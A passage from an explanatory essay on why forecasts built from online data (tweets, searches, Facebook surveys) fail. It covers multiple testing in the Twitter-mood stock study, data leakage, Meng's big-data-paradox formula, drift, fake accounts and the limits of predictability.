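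Nobody outside the team knows how many versions it tried. The 17% also holds only if the 50 attempts are independent, and models that share most of their inputs are not. Bollen and colleagues allowed for the possibility that they had picked a lucky test period, which raised their estimate of the probability to 3.4%, but not for choosing the best of several models.

A coin toss is also too weak a baseline, because the network got 11 of the 15 days right from past prices alone. A forecaster who averages 11 correct days in 15 will get at least 13 right about one time in five.

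Lachanski and Pav (2017) retested the result in *Shy of the Character Limit*. They bought tweets containing the same phrases from Twitter and got about 90% of the original data, because users had deleted the rest. Bollen and colleagues had kept their mood software private, so Lachanski and Pav built their own measures of calm and relied mainly on the one that looked most like the published chart.

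With the original dates, this measure gave results nearly as strong as the original paper's. Chance would produce relations that strong 3–8% of the time, depending on the time span. When Lachanski and Pav started the data in July 2007 instead of February 2008, the range rose to 13–29%. The original paper gave no reason for starting in February, although earlier tweets existed.

They also extended the test from 15 trading days to 40, through the end of December 2008. They used a linear regression and a more flexible model that could fit curved relationships.

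| Model | Training data from | Correct without mood, of 40 | Correct with mood, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | July 2007 | 24 | 25 |
| Flexible | July 2007 | 27 | 23 |
| Linear | February 2008 | 24 | 24 |
| Flexible | February 2008 | 20 | 22 |

Chance could easily produce differences as large as these. The original software could still have measured something the substitute missed, but the closure of Derwent Capital Markets, the hedge fund that hired Bollen and Mao as consultants, makes this less likely. The fund closed within a year, and its assets sold for about £120,000 against a guide price of £5 million. Funds close for many reasons, but one that could correctly predict the market's direction on 87% of days would have been extraordinarily profitable.

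One remedy is to demand stronger evidence when a study runs more tests. The simplest rule divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.1% for 49 tests. The strongest result for calm, with a p-value of 1.3%, would have failed. However, the rule also rejects weak relations that are real, particularly when the tests overlap, and it works only if researchers report every test they ran.

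### Leakage from the test data

Leakage happens when a model gets information in training or testing that it would not have in real use. Bollen and colleagues' method had this problem. To put the mood series on a common scale, they compared each day's mood with the average for several days before and after it, so a calm Monday scored lower if the following Thursday was calmer.

If share prices affected mood but mood had no effect on prices, Monday's adjusted score would still be related to Thursday's prices, because Thursday's mood went into it. Lachanski and Pav simulated a million days of such data and found that adjusted mood appeared to predict prices. When the adjustment uses four days on either side, the false correlation can reach about 0.11, which is large for a market so hard to predict. They could not show that this had produced the original result, because Bollen and colleagues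 did not publish the number of days they used, and the adjusted series in the re-test did not predict prices. Bollen's team also said that it gave the neural network unadjusted mood scores.

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collected 20 reviews in 17 fields, from radiology to computer security, in which researchers had found errors in their own field's machine-learning studies. Every review found leakage, with 329 affected papers in total. This total doesn't show how common leakage is in a typical field, because Kapoor and Narayanan searched for reviews that reported errors. It is probably an undercount, because most of the reviewers read only the papers and not the code.

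They sorted the errors into eight types. The attempts to predict elections, epidemics and markets supply examples of nearly all of them.

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test data | The claim that tweets had called 404 US House races correctly |
| Preparing training and test data together | Twitter mood scores that used later days' mood |
| Choosing predictors with the test data included | Search terms for German elections, chosen because they improved the predictions |
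| The same item in both training and test data | Copies of one tweet that fall on both sides of the split |
| Inputs that already contain the outcome | Tweets about Scott Brown from after he had won his Senate seat |
| Information from later than the forecast date | COVID-19 models trained on corrected case counts |
| Test cases that depend on the training cases | States held back from a model trained on the same election |
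| Test cases that are not typical | A study of retweets in 2020 that left out the most lopsided states |

Kapoor and Narayanan then examined civil war prediction. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models were far more accurate than logistic regression, a decades-old standard method. All of these papers had leaks. One filled in missing values for the training and test data together, two reused a data set with wrongly filled gaps, and one used inputs that were close substitutes for the outcome. With the leaks removed, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression. Readers could not have found any of these errors from the papers alone.

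Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers publish a "model info sheet" with each claim, arguing that the study is free of each type of leakage. They judge that the sheets would have exposed all the civil war errors, but they already knew what the errors were, so this is weak evidence that the sheets would work in practice. The sheets take little work to complete, but a researcher who mistakenly believes the data are clean will say so, and others can check only if the code and data are public.

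The safest remedy is to test a model on results its designers could not have seen, as the EMBERS tournament and the Finnish election forecasts did. But IARPA had to pay analysts to read newspapers every month for the tournament, and the Finnish project took eight years to test three forecasts.

### Users who differ from the population

A forecast can be free of leakage and still fail because the people in the data differ from the people whose behaviour it predicts. It seems natural that more data should reduce this problem. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula that shows why it often doesn't:

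estimate − truth = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the number of people in the population and n is the number in the data. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much people's answers vary, and for a yes-or-no question it is 0.5 when the population is evenly split. The data defect correlation, ρ, is the correlation across the population between being in the data and giving a particular answer. It is zero if supporters and opponents are equally likely to be in the data.

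The formula takes only a few steps to derive:

1. Let R be 1 for each person in the data and 0 for everyone else, and let X be the person's answer. The average answer in the data is the population average of R × X divided by the population average of R.
2. Subtracting the true average of X leaves the covariance of R and X divided by f, the share of the population in the data.
3. The covariance equals ρ × (standard deviation of R) × σ, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)).
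4. Dividing √(f(1 − f)) by f gives √((1 − f)/f), which is the same as √((N − n)/n).

In a hypothetical village of ten people, five are vaccinated. Four vaccinated people and one unvaccinated person answer a survey, so it puts the vaccination rate at 80% when the true rate is 50%. Here ρ is 0.6, the square root is 1 and σ is 0.5. Their product is 0.3, which equals the survey's error of 30 percentage points.

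In a random sample, the correlation ρ is around 1 divided by the square root of the population, or about 0.00006 for 255 million American adults. When people choose whether to answer, or to tweet, ρ can easily be a hundred times larger. That would still look negligible, but the formula multiplies it by √((N − n)/n), which is large whenever the data cover a small part of a large population.

Meng also worked out how large a random sample would be equally accurate:

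equivalent random sample = n/(N − n) × 1/ρ²

Meng applied this to surveys from the 2016 US presidential election in which about 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, said how they would vote. The results implied a ρ of about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump, meaning his voters were slightly less likely to take part or to say they supported him. The formula gives (0.01/0.99) × (1/0.000025), or about 400, so the 2.3 million answers estimated Trump's share about as accurately as 400 answers from a random sample would have.

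### 250,000 answers worth about ten

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) applied the same formula to COVID-19 surveys, which could be checked against the CDC's count of vaccinated adults. The largest, run by Carnegie Mellon University, recruited respondents through Facebook and received about 250,000 responses a week. By mid-May 2021 it overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points. The survey did not use records of online behaviour, but it recruited people in a similar way to studies that rely on whoever uses a platform.

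A conventional margin of error for 250,000 answers is about 0.2 points, but under the formula the real error could be much larger. The square root of (255,000,000 − 250,000)/250,000 is about 32, so with a standard deviation of 0.5, a ρ of only 0.011 gives an error of 17 points. A random sample of about nine people would be about as accurate. Bradley and colleagues, who also accounted for the survey's weighting, estimated that the April 2021 survey was equivalent to a random sample of fewer than ten people.

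A larger sample hardly reduced the bias but shrank the stated margin of error, so the wrong figure looked more certain. Meng calls this the big data paradox.

A much smaller survey by Axios and the polling company Ipsos had about 1,000 respondents in each round and was 4.2 points too high in mid-May. The CDC's figure fell within its margin of error in 10 of 11 rounds. Ipsos had recruited its panel by post and given tablets and internet access to members who had none at home. The smaller survey was also more accurate in India, where the international version of the Facebook survey had a median of 25,000 respondents and a designed survey had 2,700. According to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, the Facebook survey's errors in estimating vaccination averaged 37%, compared with 14% for the designed survey.

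Reinhart and Tibshirani, who ran the Facebook survey, accepted that it overestimated vaccination but objected to the conclusion. In *Big data, big problems* (2021), they argued that they had designed it to detect changes and compare places, and that a constant bias would affect neither. They found that its ranking of the states by vaccination agreed poorly with the CDC's in March 2021, when most adults were not yet eligible and the states had similar rates, but Kendall's tau between the two rankings had reached 0.8 by early May. A random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states as well that summer, and more than 70,000 early in the year.

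This is a good reply to the claim that the answers were nearly worthless, because the figure of about ten applies only to the national percentage. The survey also improved forecasts of COVID-19 cases in McDonald and colleagues' comparison. Reinhart and Tibshirani's evidence on trends is weaker. They found that the survey and the CDC figures had a Kendall's tau above 0.8 over time within most states. But the share of people vaccinated can only rise, so any two reasonable measures of it will put the weeks in nearly the same order. Bradley and colleagues pointed out that the survey got the speed of the rise wrong, with its error growing from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May.

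The most common remedy is weighting, which counts people from under-represented groups more heavily. The Facebook survey weighted by age and sex but not by education or race, and people without a college degree remained under-represented by nearly 20 points. Weighting by education and race would probably have helped, but a Census Bureau survey that did both was still 14 points too high in mid-May. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one March round of the Axios-Ipsos data using only age and sex, its overestimate rose by one point, to 2 points, while the Facebook survey was 11 points too high. How Ipsos recruited its respondents therefore mattered more than the weighting.

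Careful recruitment is slow and expensive, and produces samples too small to describe individual counties. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small and medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the CDC's figure, so a small sample does not guarantee quality.

Another remedy is to adjust the data to match a trusted figure. From June 2021, one US polling organisation weighted its COVID-19 surveys so that their vaccination rate matched the CDC's. This removes the error in that rate by design and may reduce errors in related answers, but it requires an official figure, which for elections is available only after the vote. The formula has the same limit, because forecasters can calculate ρ only once they know the true figure.

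The formula also assumes that each record, such as a tweet or like, shows a person's true answer, but people often mention a party they dislike, as the German studies found.

### When the relation changes

The Facebook survey's error grew over time, and the errors of the Finnish election forecasts also changed, so a forecaster cannot simply measure a bias once and subtract it. Bradley and colleagues explain that ρ can rise even if nobody becomes more or less likely to answer surveys. Early in 2021, vaccination depended mostly on eligibility. Once every adult was eligible, it depended more on personal choice, and the people who chose to get vaccinated may also have been more willing to answer surveys.

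Drift is a change over time in the relation between the signal and the outcome. It makes a correct score go out of date, unlike leakage, which makes a published score wrong from the start. The signal can drift because a platform changes, as Google did when it began to suggest related searches, or because its users change, as Twitter's did during its early growth. The subject can also change. The words that marked a vulnerable Democrat in the 2010 House races were less useful in 2012.

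The main remedy is to refit the model often on recent data, but how far back the data goes also matters. Suppose a model has 150 weeks of data when the relation between online behaviour and the outcome suddenly changes. ARGO, the flu model, uses only the latest 104 weeks, while the Michigan job-loss index used all data since its start. The table shows how much of each model's training data would reflect the new relation.

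| Time since the change | Latest 104 weeks only | All weeks since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25% | 15% |
| 1 year | 50% | 26% |
| 2 years | 100% | 41% |

This difference may help explain why ARGO kept beating its baseline while the Michigan index stopped tracking unemployment claims, although the two models predicted different things. Refitting also cannot capture new slang for losing a job unless someone adds it to the list of phrases.

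Short windows leave fewer examples to learn from, which makes the weights less stable, so ARGO needed a penalty on nonzero weights. They also drop rare events such as the last pandemic. Refitting also needs a steady supply of official results, but a platform may change completely between one election and the next.

Changes in access to data are even harder to handle, because no statistical method can replace data that a forecaster cannot collect. Lachanski and Pav write that when Bollen and colleagues published their paper, Twitter let anyone collect all public tweets for free, although storing and analysing a year's worth was difficult. Twitter ended free access in 2023, and that year the Finnish project had to take its counts from Bing's search results.

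Paying for the data solves only part of the problem. Lachanski and Pav could buy old tweets but not the deleted ones, and they could not test whether the missing tenth mattered, though they thought that very unlikely. Researchers can keep their own copies from the start, but they will then hold posts that users have since deleted. It is safer to rely on sources with a duty to publish, such as election authorities and health agencies, but these are slower, and speed was the main reason for using online data.

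### Fake accounts and AI-written posts

Online signals are also easy to fake. Suppose that 1,000 people each post once about an election, 520 for candidate A and 480 for candidate B. Someone who supports B then creates 50 accounts and posts four times for B from each. A's share of the posts falls from 52% to 43%, though nobody has changed their vote. Counting accounts instead of posts reduces the error, but A's share is still only 49.5%, so the predicted winner is still wrong.

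Automated posts can also make a useless signal look good, as job advertisements did when researchers compared tweets about jobs with consumer confidence.

The usual remedy is to filter such posts out. For *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, a study of how links spread on Twitter, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) used Microsoft's software to score every tweet for spam and discarded the worst, which left 1.47 billion tweets from February 2015. They then kept only tweets linking to 100 popular English-language websites, partly to make sure that the content was legitimate, which left 852 million.

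Strict filtering also discards real people. A rule that keeps only popular websites removes users who share local news, and those users may vote differently from everyone else. The Microsoft software was private, so outsiders could not check which accounts it rejected. Forecasters usually have no reliable list of fake accounts to test a filter against.

Language models make fake posts harder to filter out. Many fake campaigns could once be detected because they repeated the same wording, but an operator can now have a model write every post differently. AI can also change the data without any deception. If many real users let a chatbot draft their posts, their wording will change even if their opinions don't. A prediction model that had learned which words went with which polls, as Beauchamp's did in 2012, would then be relying on associations that no longer hold.

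Secrecy is another defence. Google did not publish the search terms behind Flu Trends, but this also prevented outsiders from finding out why the model failed.

Forecasts are more robust when the online signal can move them only a little. Flooding Twitter with posts could hardly have changed the forecasts from the model of the 2010 House races that included incumbency and past votes. But such a model also responds little to real changes in support that show up in genuine posts.

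### Limits that better data cannot remove

Some errors would remain even with honest users, a stable platform and no leakage. Martin and colleagues distinguish errors that come from a poor model or missing data, which more work can reduce, from errors that come from chance in the outcome itself. They describe success as a mix of skill and luck. "Skill" covers every lasting quality of a post or its author that affects how far the post spreads, and luck is everything else. A perfect model would know the skill exactly, and its best possible score would be

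R² = 1 − (variation among posts of equal skill) ÷ (variation among all posts)

The highest possible R² falls from 1, when posts of equal skill all do equally well, to 0, when their success varies as much as that of posts in general.

Posts that are identical in every way anyone could measure beforehand can still spread very differently by luck. Suppose someone has 100 followers, and each has a 0.5% chance of sharing any given post. Posts average half a share each, but 61% get none, while a few get two or more and may then reach thousands of people.

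Martin and colleagues tried to predict how many retweets each link would get, using only information available before it went out. They trained their models on the first three weeks of February 2015 and tested them on the last week.

| Information used | R² on the test week |
|---|---|
| The content and its past success | below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as follower count | about 0.2 |
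| User's past retweets added, all tweets | 0.42 |
| User's past retweets added, tweets with complete data | 0.48 |

The number of retweets a user had received in the past predicted almost as well on its own as all the information together. Martin and colleagues concluded that much of the remaining variation was chance, though they accept that better predictors might turn up. The small gain from adding the other information does not prove their conclusion, since that information may have repeated what past retweets already captured.

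They therefore simulated a network of 7 million users in which they controlled everything, including how likely each post was to spread. With perfect knowledge of the network and of each post, a model could do much better than any had done on real data. But even small errors in estimating how likely a post was to spread sharply lowered the best possible score. They concluded that the real limit was probably close to what they had achieved on real data, because a forecaster never knows that likelihood exactly.

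They also expected the limits to be even lower in other social systems where data are harder to get. That does not seem to hold for US House elections, where the previous result alone predicts much of the next. A vote share adds up hundreds of thousands of separate choices, most of which people repeat from one election to the next, so chance differences largely cancel out. The spread of a post, by contrast, depends on a chain in which each share makes the next possible, so an early accident can decide the outcome.

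Spontaneous protests are more like the spread of a post than like a vote, and chance may partly explain why EMBERS missed the start of Brazil's 2013 protests. More tweets might have helped it detect anger about bus fares, but that anger did not determine which day's march would grow.

Forecasters can respond by predicting averages for groups. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier study of Twitter in which the model accounted for only about a third of the variation between individual posts, yet its average predictions matched the actual averages almost perfectly. A company could use such a model to estimate how many shares a thousand posts would get, but not which post would succeed. Group averages also lack the detail a government needs to know where the next protest will turn violent.

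They can also wait until a process has started. The COVID-19 early warnings were more accurate one week ahead than two, but a shorter warning leaves less time to act.

Forecasters can give a probability instead of naming a single outcome. Giving a probability is more honest but harder to check. If a forecaster puts the chance of a protest at 70% and none takes place, the forecast may still have been a good one. Only a long run of such forecasts can show whether protests follow about 70% of the time, and for elections, collecting enough forecasts may take decades.
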